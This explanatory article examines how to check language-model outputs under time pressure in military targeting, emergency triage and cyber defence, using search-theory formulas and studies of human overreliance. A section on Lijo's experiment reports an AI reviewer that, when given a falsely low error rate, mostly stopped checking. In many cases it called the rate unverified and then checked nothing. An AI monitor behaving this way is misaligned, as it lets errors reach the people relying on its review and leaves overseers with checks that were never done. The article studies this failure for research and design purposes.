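# Verifying Language Model Outputs in Time-Critical Decisions

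## What does it mean to verify a language model's output when a decision cannot wait?

Verifying a language model's output means checking whether that particular output is correct enough to act on. A lawyer who gets a list of precedents from a model can look each of them up before filing. An officer with a missile launcher in view, a nurse with a full waiting room or an engineer watching an intruder move through a network has much less time, and a correct answer that comes too late can do as much harm as a wrong one. The difficulty is learning enough about an answer to justify acting on it while there is still time to act. Armed forces already use language models in such work, and hospitals are studying them for it.

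### Why the answers need checking

A language model is a program that takes some text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers set those probabilities by training the program on very large amounts of writing. The program usually picks tokens partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token, so it should give the same answer every time.

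In practice, a model can still give different answers to the same request at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because the server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in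 AI agents, gives the same explanation. Thinking Machines Lab also wrote code that keeps the order fixed, and with it all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the fixed order raised the time for a set of requests from 26 seconds to 42.

A model can be wrong every time it is asked the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and the paper traces them to two stages of training. A model first learns patterns from a large body of text, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the paper predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth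 of birthdays wrong. Developers then refine the model and judge it largely by tests that award one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". On these tests, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

The researchers ran that example in May 2025, and newer models may well answer this question correctly. The argument about scoring applies to any model whose developers reward it this way. It also explains why fluency is a poor guide when time is short, because the model gives a guess as an exact date, in the same confident form as a fact.

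### Time, error and three kinds of checking

The decision window is the time between the moment a decision is needed and the moment it is too late to matter. Part of it goes to latency, the time between a request to the model and its usable answer, and part to carrying out the decision. Checking gets what is left:

time for checking ≤ decision window − latency − time to act

If the window is 60 seconds, the latency is 10 seconds and an order takes 20 seconds to reach a pilot, the checker has at most 30 seconds to verify the output.

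Operational tempo is the rate at which an organisation must make and carry out decisions. Military interest in a high tempo owes much to the American strategist John Boyd, who described combat as a repeating loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, notes that US doctrine has adopted Boyd's idea that the side that completes the loop faster and more accurately often succeeds. Software can raise the tempo well beyond what people can check. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 battle-management problems in one hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds, from each company. Staff can sample or filter the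 output, but they cannot read all of it.

An escaped error occurs when a wrong output passes every check and someone acts on it. Lateness is a separate failure, and reducing one tends to increase the other. For example, a check that catches every mistake but always finishes after the deadline lets no errors escape, but it also prevents any decision from being made in time.

Verification concerns a single output, while evaluation measures how a model or a whole system performs over many cases against stated criteria. Suppose a hospital compares a model's urgency ratings with those of experts for 1,000 past patients and finds 950 of them right. A nurse seeing the next patient knows that the model's rating is probably right, but still cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. In an audit, someone who did not make the decisions examines records of the model's use after those decisions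 were made. For example, an outside doctor might review a month of the hospital's ratings and how the nurses acted on them.

These activities mostly happen at different times. Before deployment, testers have weeks and can choose difficult cases, but they have to guess which cases will matter. During the decision, the checker has the real case but almost no time. Afterwards, an examiner has time again and often knows the outcome, but the findings can only help with later decisions. In *LLM Forensic Evaluation*, Nias, Aryal and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this last stage that treats outputs as material for later analysis and sorts breakdowns in reasoning and communication into types. Their results are preliminary.

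Some of the slow work of verification can be done before a decision is needed. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, describe designs in which engineers prove before deployment that a policy for permitted actions is sound. During use, software only has to compare each proposed action with the policy.

### Three settings with different clocks

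How much a check must achieve depends on who acts on the output. Drinkall distinguishes models that advise people in conversation, systems that suggest courses of action but cannot carry them out, and agents that have authority to act. A course of action is a detailed option for carrying out a task, such as sending a particular aircraft and weapon against a particular target.

The US Air Force doctrine publication *Targeting* distinguishes deliberate targeting, used when there is time to put a target in a plan, from dynamic targeting, used when the target turns up too late for that. Some targets are fleeting and require an immediate response. The time available can also shrink after the planning is done. In the publication's example, ground forces want a bridge destroyed at a set moment to trap an enemy. If the enemy moves faster than expected and is about to use the bridge for an attack,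 the strike may have to happen immediately.

The software proposes and ranks options, and a person decides. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes the main US platform, which American forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. Maven's recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other assets available for a strike. A user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, selects one and gives the order. Language models let users ask questions and get answers in ordinary language and, according to a former Maven technology chief whom CSIS cites, help analysts develop courses of action. Newer plans also leave the decision to people. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says software agents will give commanders options "within seconds" but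 will not select or strike targets themselves.

A wrong match can kill civilians or friendly troops, or send an aircraft with the wrong weapon, and nobody can undo a strike. A late match lets the target escape. Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* describes how US pilots in the 1991 Gulf War struggled to hit mobile Scud launchers before the launchers fired. General John Jumper later set the goal of striking such targets in "single-digit minutes". In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". The same statement says that synchronising targeting across the Middle East command takes hours, down from weeks, so the figure of seconds can describe only some steps.

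Emergency department staff sort arriving patients by urgency, often using the five-level Emergency Severity Index. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* explains that the level depends on both how ill patients are and what tests and treatment they will probably need. A language model can read the notes taken at arrival and propose a level, which a nurse or doctor accepts or changes. Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, count both undertriage and overtriage as risks to patients and to resources. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, point out that unnecessary priority makes crowding worse, so overtriaging one patient can delay care for another.

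The time available to check a model's output in triage varies from patient to patient. There is no time to consult a model when a patient has stopped breathing, but someone with a sprained ankle can wait for hours. A slow check also delays everyone further back in the queue. However, a nurse can reassess a patient in the waiting room and correct the triage level, so some errors missed at first can still be caught.

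**Response to a cyber intrusion.** When monitoring software raises an alarm, a model can summarise records of network activity, estimate whether an intruder is present and propose a response, such as disconnecting a computer from the network or locking an account. A security analyst usually approves the step, though some organisations let software take simple measures alone. A delayed response or a missed intrusion gives the intruder time to copy data or reach other machines, while acting on a false alarm can shut down a system that a hospital or factory needs. Defenders may have seconds to stop malicious software that spreads by itself or days to stop a patient spy, and they often do not know at first which they face. They can reconnect a computer they isolated by mistake, so it can make sense to act on weaker evidence than a strike would require.

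### The model, the agent and the deployed system

In their work on military command, Richard and colleagues describe three levels at which testers can gather evidence about such a tool. The model is the AI system that interprets, reasons and selects actions. The agent is the model together with its memory, its tools and the program that calls them in turn. The deployed system consists of agents and their operators inside an organisation.

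Good test results for a model do not establish how an agent built on it will behave, because each of the agent's outputs becomes the input to its next step. If a model got 98% of single steps right, errors were independent and nothing corrected them, a 20-step task would succeed with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Richard and colleagues warn that independence is doubtful in such chains, since an early error changes every later step. The true figure could be higher or lower, and only trials of the whole chain can measure it. An agent also chooses some of its own sources while it works, so testers cannot fix all its inputs in advance. If it keeps a memory, it may behave differently next week even if nobody has changed the software.

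Connecting agents to each other and to people creates failures that do not exist in any single part. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a planning system divides work among three agents, which handle supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each returns a valid plan, but the plans assume different positions for the same forces and different timetables, so the defect appears only when the system combines them. Staff officers used to catch such conflicts by talking to each other, but the software has replaced those conversations. Operators also have limits. An agent that did well in testing may send an officer more recommendations than anyone can examine, and the officer may start approving them out of habit.

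The paper bases its argument on a dozen interviews and a review of 240 testing practices drawn from 26 publications, mainly American, British and NATO. It reports no new experiments, and classified programmes may already fill some of the gaps it finds. It establishes that a result at one level leaves questions open at the next, but how often real systems fail in these ways has yet to be measured.

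### The assurance case

An assurance case is engineers' standard way to set out what a body of tests is supposed to prove. It consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that links the two. The claim is what must be true for the system to be acceptable in its intended use. The evidence comes from testing the system and evaluating the resulting data against criteria. The argument is the reasoning for why the test results should hold in service. Whoever decides whether to field the system then weighs the assurance case against need, cost and schedule.

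The argument is the easiest part of an assurance case to leave unwritten. Another of Richard and colleagues' scenarios concerns an agent that maintains the picture of ships and aircraft around a naval task group from one watch to the next. The claim, which is clear and the right one to make, is that an officer coming on duty receives a reliable picture. The evidence is a set of well-run tests in which the picture was accurate. The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is that the ship runs the same version of the software that the testers examined.

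The software version is the same one that was tested, so no rule calls for a new test. But the agent has been storing its own inferences alongside the sensors' observations without marking which is which, and it passes both on at every change of watch. As a result, the officer cannot tell a ship that radar detected from one that the agent inferred. The testers examined an agent without that history. Freezing the memory in its tested state would make the test results apply again, but the agent could then no longer do its job of carrying an up-to-date picture from one watch to the next.

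## How much checking is worth the time it takes?

The decision window limits how long anyone can check an output, but it can be right to stop well before the limit. Each extra minute of checking may reveal an error but also delays the decision. The best time to stop depends on how often the model is wrong, how quickly a checker finds its mistakes, and how much harm a wrong action or a minute of delay would cause.

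### How quickly checking finds errors

The mathematics comes from a theory of searching that Bernard Koopman set out in a confidential 1946 report for the US Navy. He later published it in three papers titled *The Theory of Search*, ending with Koopman (1957). The US Coast Guard applied the theory to rescue work in the 1950s, and maritime rescue services worldwide still use it, according to *Compatibility of Land SAR Procedures with Search Theory*, a report on land searches.

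Suppose an output contains one error. The chance that a checker finds it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time needed to find an error that is there. The formula describes someone who searches steadily with no clue where the error is, so the chance of finding it in the next minute never changes. If κ is 2 minutes, the checker finds 39% of errors in one minute, 63% in two and 86% in four. The early minutes are worth the most.

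De Guenin's *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961) called this assumption "fairly realistic" for many military searches but said it had "definite drawbacks" in others. For language models, κ also varies with the output. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on AI in research, says the time for checking depends on how novel the material is, what evidence is available, how expert the checker is and what is at stake. An officer might spot a wrong map reference in seconds if the original report is on the same screen, but need half an hour to find a bad assumption about the enemy's intentions.

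### When checking stops paying

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies Koopman's law to people who check AI drafts. A draft is wrong with probability q. An error the checker finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs someone c minutes later. The checker wants to keep the total expected minutes as low as possible. Under these assumptions, checking pays only if the error rate is above

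q† = κ/(c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold error rate q† is 0.85%. Above it, the best checking time is κ·ln(q/q†), which is about 12 minutes for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and less than one minute for a model that is wrong 1% of the time. Every tenfold fall in the error rate shortens the best checking time by 11.5 minutes, as long as the rate stays above the threshold.

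A better model therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate, because a checker who knows the model has improved checks less, and errors still escape in 0.85% of drafts. The escape rate starts to fall only when the model's own error rate drops below the threshold and checking stops. In this example, it takes 352 clean drafts in a row to show that a model has reached that point.

The result is exact only if detection follows the exponential law and the checker sets the checking time in advance. If the checker stops at the first error, the escape rate falls from 0.84% for a model that errs 2% of the time to 0.60% for one that errs 30% of the time. The logarithmic rule does not hold for other detection curves.

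A checker can also misjudge the model. If the true error rate is m times what the checker believes, and the checker still does some checking, the extra loss is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft. With κ = 5, a checker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value finishes about 12 minutes sooner, but the total time, including dealing with escaped errors, rises by 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold adds only 7 minutes. A checker who is unsure of the error rate therefore does better to assume a high one. The exact figures depend on the exponential law, but Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, trusting a model too much never leads to more checking or fewer escaped errors.

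### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo then tested parts of the model in 540 sessions with AI systems. Each draft gave three figures for each of three companies, taken from financial filings published after the models' training data was collected. Lijo either left a draft correct or planted one wrong figure in it, such as a number from an earlier period. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's statement at a time, so checking the whole draft took nine lookups. Under its instructions, each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error lost 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth the time if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts were wrong.

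One lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. The returns diminished, as in Koopman's law, but there was no long tail of hard-to-find errors because nine lookups covered everything there was to search.

When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but without the gradual increase the model predicts. In 96% of these reviews, it made either no lookups or nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three reviews out of four, and at 10% or higher it checked everything in every review.

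The clearest result was that the AI let errors through when told the drafts were more reliable than they were. Lijo had it review 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30% under different instructions. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Under the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes per draft but caused 135 minutes of later losses. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped, as in 26 of 40 reviews the AI described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

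The test covered a single reviewer model whose instructions stated the penalties it faced, and the planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. It had no human participants, so it gives no direct evidence about people. It is relevant to designs in which one AI system checks another, because a wrong figure for the reliability of the system being checked was enough to stop most of the checking.

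### Adding the cost of delay

In Lijo's model, a minute of checking costs one minute of the checker's time. In an emergency it costs more, because a patient or a pilot is waiting too. Let h be the cost of each minute of delay, in the same units as the cost c of a wrong action. If repair costs are left out, then

expected loss = q·c·exp(−V/κ) + h·V

The first part is the chance that an error escapes multiplied by what it costs, and the second is the price of the delay. At first, checking reduces the expected loss from errors by qc/κ per minute, and this gain shrinks as the search goes on. The checker should stop when the gain has fallen to h, which happens at

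V = κ·ln(qc/(hκ))

If qc is below hκ, even the first moment of checking does more harm than it prevents, so the best checking time is zero. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) derive this rule in *Queue & AI* for a reviewer who keeps other tasks waiting. The algebra is the same when the delay harms the decision under review.

In a hypothetical case, the model is wrong 10% of the time, a wrong action causes a loss of 1,000 units, and κ is 2 minutes. Without checking, the expected loss is 100 units per output.

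| Cost of delay per minute (h) | Mean time to find an error (κ) | Time limit | Checking time | Escaped errors, share of outputs | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 min | none | 3.2 min | 2% | 52 |
| 25 | 2 min | none | 1.4 min | 5% | 85 |
| 50 | 2 min | none | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| 10 | 2 min | 1 min | 1 min | 6% | 71 |
| 10 | 0.5 min | none | 1.5 min | 0.5% | 20 |
| 10 | 0.5 min | 1 min | 1 min | 1.4% | 24 |

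When each minute of delay adds 50 units of loss, checking is not worth starting, but the output may still be unsafe to use. The formula compares different amounts of checking and leaves out the option of ignoring the model. An officer who could decide immediately without the model, and would be wrong 8% of the time, would lose only 80 units on average and should do that instead.

### Easier checking or a better model

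Cutting κ from 2 minutes to half a minute reduces the expected loss from 52 to 20 when each minute of delay adds 10 units of loss. A developer might achieve this by linking every claim in an output to its source record, so that the checker doesn't have to search for it. A faster model would have to answer 3.2 minutes sooner to reduce the loss as much. If the current model takes only 10 seconds to answer, even an instant answer would reduce the loss by less than 2 units.

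The comparison is similar under a hard deadline. Suppose the model takes 10 seconds to answer, which leaves the checker one minute. Removing the 10-second delay lowers the escape rate from 6.1% to 5.6%, while the easier check lowers it to 1.4%. Speed matters more when a model takes several minutes to answer, as an agent may on a long task.

A more accurate model could also reduce the loss to 20, but its error rate would have to fall from 10% to 2%. Errors would still escape in 2% of cases, compared with 0.5% with the easier check. Making checking easier can also increase the time worth spending on it. When each minute of delay adds 50 units of loss, the lower κ makes 42 seconds of checking worthwhile where none was before, and escaped errors fall from 10% to 2.5% of cases.

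### When outputs queue for a checker

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where errors have serious consequences, states that when there are many outputs to check, their number multiplied by the time each needs cannot exceed the reviewers' available time. At 3.2 minutes each, one person can check about 18 outputs an hour. If 40 arrive in an hour, each gets 1.5 minutes, and missed errors rise from 2% to 4.7%.

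Choosing a solution to each problem before checking takes much less time than checking every solution first. At 3.2 minutes each, checking all the solutions that one company's software produced in an hour of the US Air Force experiment would take more than 300 hours. Checking only the chosen solution for each of the 20 or so problems would take about 64 minutes, although a person or a system would still have to choose well.

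A queue also changes how much checking is worthwhile, because every minute spent on one output delays all those behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo model a reviewer who can glance at a draft, estimate its risk and decide whether to look closer. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows and the value of the reviewer's time triples. The risk at which a closer look is worthwhile then rises from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer lets riskier drafts through just when they are more common. This is the best policy for a reviewer with too little time, not a sign of laziness or bias, so a reminder to be careful wouldn't change it, but more reviewers or fewer outputs would.

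A good estimate of each output's risk saves checking time. Suppose half the outputs in the invented case have a 2% chance of being wrong and the other half an 18% chance, and the checker can tell which are which. At h = 10, the safer half needs no checking and each output in the riskier half gets 4.4 minutes. The average checking time falls from 3.2 minutes to 2.2, and escaped errors still make up 2% of the outputs in each half. Overall accuracy is a poor predictor of this saving. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement in which two systems 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy needed human review rates of 39.2% and 29.6% to reach the same reliability.

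A fixed threshold can also help an opponent. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest making some checks random, because attackers who learn which cases get little attention can aim just below the threshold. The risk matters in cyber defence and in war, where an enemy may influence the data that a model reads.

### When the checker does not bear the cost

The formula also assumes that the checker cares about all the harm an error causes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, have an AI system do it and check the result, or pass the AI's result on unchecked. The worker weighs success against effort, while the employer gains more from success and bears only part of the effort.

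In the paper's illustrative case, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65% of the time. A success instead of a failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who bears 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. A quick worker spends only 1 unit of effort on doing the task by hand. Checking skill runs from 0 to 1, and below about 0.35 this worker does everything by hand. Just above that level, the worker gives every task to the AI and checks enough to catch about a third of its errors. This slight gain in checking skill lowers the success rate from 75% to 74% and the employer's net benefit from 7.2 units to 7.0.

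The switch is sudden because the worker's gain is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so a worker who gains from delegating one task gains most by delegating all of them. When the paper subtracts from this gain a term that grows faster than the share delegated, some workers delegate only part of their tasks and the switch becomes gradual, but the best choice for some workers still harms the employer.

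The damage is greater when a worker cannot check at all. Such a worker loses 1.4 units of success by relying on the AI, and so will delegate without checking if manual work is a greater burden than that. When a worker right at this threshold switches, the employer's benefit falls from 7.1 to 4.9. Improving the AI can also reduce the employer's benefit. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the quick worker from the earlier example, now with no checking skill, also switches to unchecked delegation, and the employer's benefit falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

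Time pressure can have the same effect. Huang and colleagues add a limit on a worker's time or attention. When manual work no longer fits within that limit, workers who are poor at checking delegate to the AI without checking its output, even though they would have avoided the AI with more time.

All of this is theoretical, though the paper fits the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases as an illustration. The clinician matched the experts in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI, and took about a third less time with the AI. The two-case difference is too small to show that the AI made the clinician less accurate.

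One remedy in the paper is to reward workers for checking when the employer can observe it. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, study a similar problem between firms that resell AI answers and their customers. Checking reduces errors exponentially in their model too, but customers cannot see how much a firm checks. Firms check only if they care about future business, and they then check more as the share of customers with a lot to lose from errors rises. This incentive depends on customers noticing errors and leaving, but errors are hard to notice when a wrong recommendation looks the same as bad luck.

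### Where the calculation breaks down

Some errors cannot be found however long the check takes, because the information needed to find them is missing. If a model recommends a drug and the patient's allergy to it is not in the record, rereading the record will not help. Bartolucci and Vivo include a share of errors that no review can catch. If that share is one fifth in the invented case with h = 10, escaped errors double from 2% to 4%. The best checking time falls slightly, to 2.8 minutes, because checking can catch fewer errors. A nurse who suspects this kind of error should spend the time asking the patient.

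Using the wrong checks can also leave errors undetected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks.

The formula also leaves out false alarms, in which a checker rejects a correct output. It counts every detected error as fixed, but an officer who discovers a bad recommendation at the last moment may have no time to get another.

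The harm from delay rarely grows at a steady rate. A mobile launcher may stay in place for ten minutes and then drive away, so checking for nine minutes does almost no harm, but checking for eleven means missing the opportunity entirely. If someone can predict the deadline, the checker should use the available time and stop just before it.

People also disagree about how much harm a wrong action does. This disagreement has a limited effect on the best checking time, which grows with the logarithm of the harm. In the invented case with h = 10, anyone who puts the harm above 200 units should do some checking, and each doubling of the harm adds only 1.4 minutes. With a one-minute limit, everyone who puts it above about 330 units should use the full minute, whether their figure is 500 or 50,000.

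Lijo suggests leaving open how serious an error is and reporting the point at which the decision changes. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants working without AI got a difficult task right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those who used GPT-4 after some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60% of the time. Dividing the 11.5 minutes saved by the 24.5-point rise in the error rate gives about 47 minutes, so using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less time than that to correct.

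No such figure exists for a death, so a hospital or a commander may refuse to trade lives against minutes and instead set a maximum rate of escaped errors. The law of detection still gives the checking time needed to meet that limit. A checker with κ = 2 minutes needs 9.2 minutes to reduce a 10% error rate to 0.1%, and one with κ = 0.5 minutes needs 2.3. Checking alone cannot meet the limit if the decision window is shorter than the required time, or if a fifth of the errors cannot be found at all.

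## How well do people check a model's advice under time pressure?

The calculations above apply to a checker who searches steadily until time runs out, but people who have just read a plausible answer may barely search at all. Automation bias is people's tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or their own judgement. It leads to overreliance, accepting a model's advice when it is wrong.

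### A timed experiment with simulated advice

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked people online to act as doctors to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines. Some rules led to a further symptom, which the participant then had to apply another rule to. Two medicines worked for each alien, but one treated more of the symptoms. The better medicine scored 1, the other 0.5 and anything else 0.

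The researchers programmed the advice instead of using a language model. It named the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so a player who always copied it would score 0.70. Each recommendation came with a short reason. One group of players saw the advice together with the puzzle, and a second saw it only after giving a first answer, which they could then change. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles without advice, and a fourth worked alone. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that a player adopted. To create time pressure, they showed a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each alien, which turned red at zero but did not stop the player.

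In the first experiment, 159 people played four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. For players who saw advice first, the timers cut the average time per puzzle from 48 seconds to 39. Their score fell from 0.74 to 0.72 and their overreliance rose from 51% to 56%, though chance could explain the rise in overreliance. Players who answered before seeing advice sped up from 65 seconds to 56. Their score stayed at 0.75, and their overreliance rose from 37% to 42%. After playing a timed block, people kept hurrying in untimed ones, which made the effect of the timers harder to measure.

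The second experiment therefore gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or without them.

| When advice appeared | Timers | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | no | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Never | yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Before the player's answer | no | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Before the player's answer | yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
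| After a first answer | no | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Random mix | no | 0.73 | 76 | 50% |
| Random mix | yes | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Without timers, the three forms of advice did about equally well. With timers, overreliance on advice shown first was 18 percentage points higher, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Answering before seeing the advice kept overreliance 15 points lower but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and the difference in score was too small to be reliable. At those average speeds, a player completes about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earns about 22 points with advice first, compared with 22 puzzles and 17 points with advice second. Seeing advice first is therefore better if a mistake means only a lost point, but may be worse if a wrong medicine does much more harm than keeping a patient waiting.

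The half of players who relied less on bad advice scored higher than both the unaided players and the program. The other half mostly did no better than the program, because someone who copies advice can only match its accuracy. To beat the program, a player has to notice bad recommendations and replace them. Players could easily miss the error when the program recommended the second-best medicine, because a quick check confirmed that it worked without revealing a better one.

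Part of this result is true by definition, because people who copy fewer bad answers will get more right. However, the researchers also sorted players using only their first ten minutes, and nearly the same pattern appeared in the second ten. So overreliance was a fairly stable habit, though personality questionnaires hardly predicted it. The players were members of the public solving logic puzzles with all the information on screen, so the percentages may not apply in a hospital or a command post.

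### Wrong advice from real language models

Doctors also follow wrong advice from real models, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to judge their output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

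Doctors who received the flawed set scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received the error-free set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for doctors with the flawed set and 90.5% for the others. These scores cover all six cases, but the flawed set contained errors in only three. If the errors affected only those three cases, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores on them was about 28 points.

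The trial had no group without advice, so part of the gap may reflect the absence of correct advice rather than harm from the errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison, and wrong advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached unaided. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped even though it did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice.

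*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that a model made on its own. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the response and sources from a system built on the open model Llama 4 Scout and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

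The paper's counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. Doctors had the right answer in 48 of those 92 before they saw the advice and in only 31 afterwards. Overall, the doctors and the model together did worse than the model alone, which was right 87.5% of the time. Human approval might still be useful if it stopped the most dangerous errors, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

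A trial with real patients gives a more reassuring result. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors without it. But a doctor who accepts a correct assessment may write the same note as one who reached it alone, and the comparison did not test how doctors respond to wrong advice.

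Experience partly protects people against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging study, also found that a higher level of training was strongly protective, but it had only 20 participants, all still in specialist training.

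### What a shorter deadline does

Time pressure makes people less accurate even when they have no advice to check. *The PERFORM Study* found that trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly with unlimited time and 49.6% under a time limit. Language models' accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. A doctor who would get half the cases wrong without advice would have difficulty spotting a model's mistakes in the same amount of time.

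Good advice also helps more when time is short. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to decide whether a city should accept a polluting company's settlement offer. Participants had seven documents of mixed reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay, which earned points for sound arguments and use of sources. Some could use a GPT-4o chatbot throughout, some only during the first or last third of the time, and some not at all.

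With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot at the start scored 3.8 on average, those without it scored 2.8, and those who got it at the end scored 1.9. With 30 minutes, early users scored lowest, at 4.5, while late users and those without the chatbot both scored 5.8. The effect of when people got the chatbot clearly depended on how much time they had, but the pairwise differences among the 30-minute groups were not reliable. The chatbot's answers matched the documents in the researchers' own tests, so the experiment measured how much people gain from mostly good advice and did not test how well they resist bad advice.

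Taking more time does not guarantee a better check. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants spent longer on decisions when more was at stake, but they also tended to follow wrong AI advice more often.

### Why people miss errors

**Anchoring.** People who see a number or a diagnosis tend to start from it and adjust too little. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They worked alone at first and then, two weeks later, with the output of an image-recognition model. A 10-second countdown ran for half of the images. When the final estimate lies between the expert's own and the model's, the calculation is

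final estimate = own estimate + w × (model's estimate − own estimate)

where w is the weight given to the advice. On average, w was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. An expert who would have said 20% and then sees a model's estimate of 60% ends up at about 39% without the countdown and 42% with it.

Moving halfway towards independent advice of similar quality is sensible, but the experts also moved towards the model when it was wrong. In 7% of assessments, bad advice led an expert to change a correct judgement to an incorrect one, putting the sample on the wrong side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. The average error in those cases rose from 19 percentage points to 28 under the countdown, although 19 cases per condition are too few for a firm comparison. More experienced experts gave the advice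 less weight.

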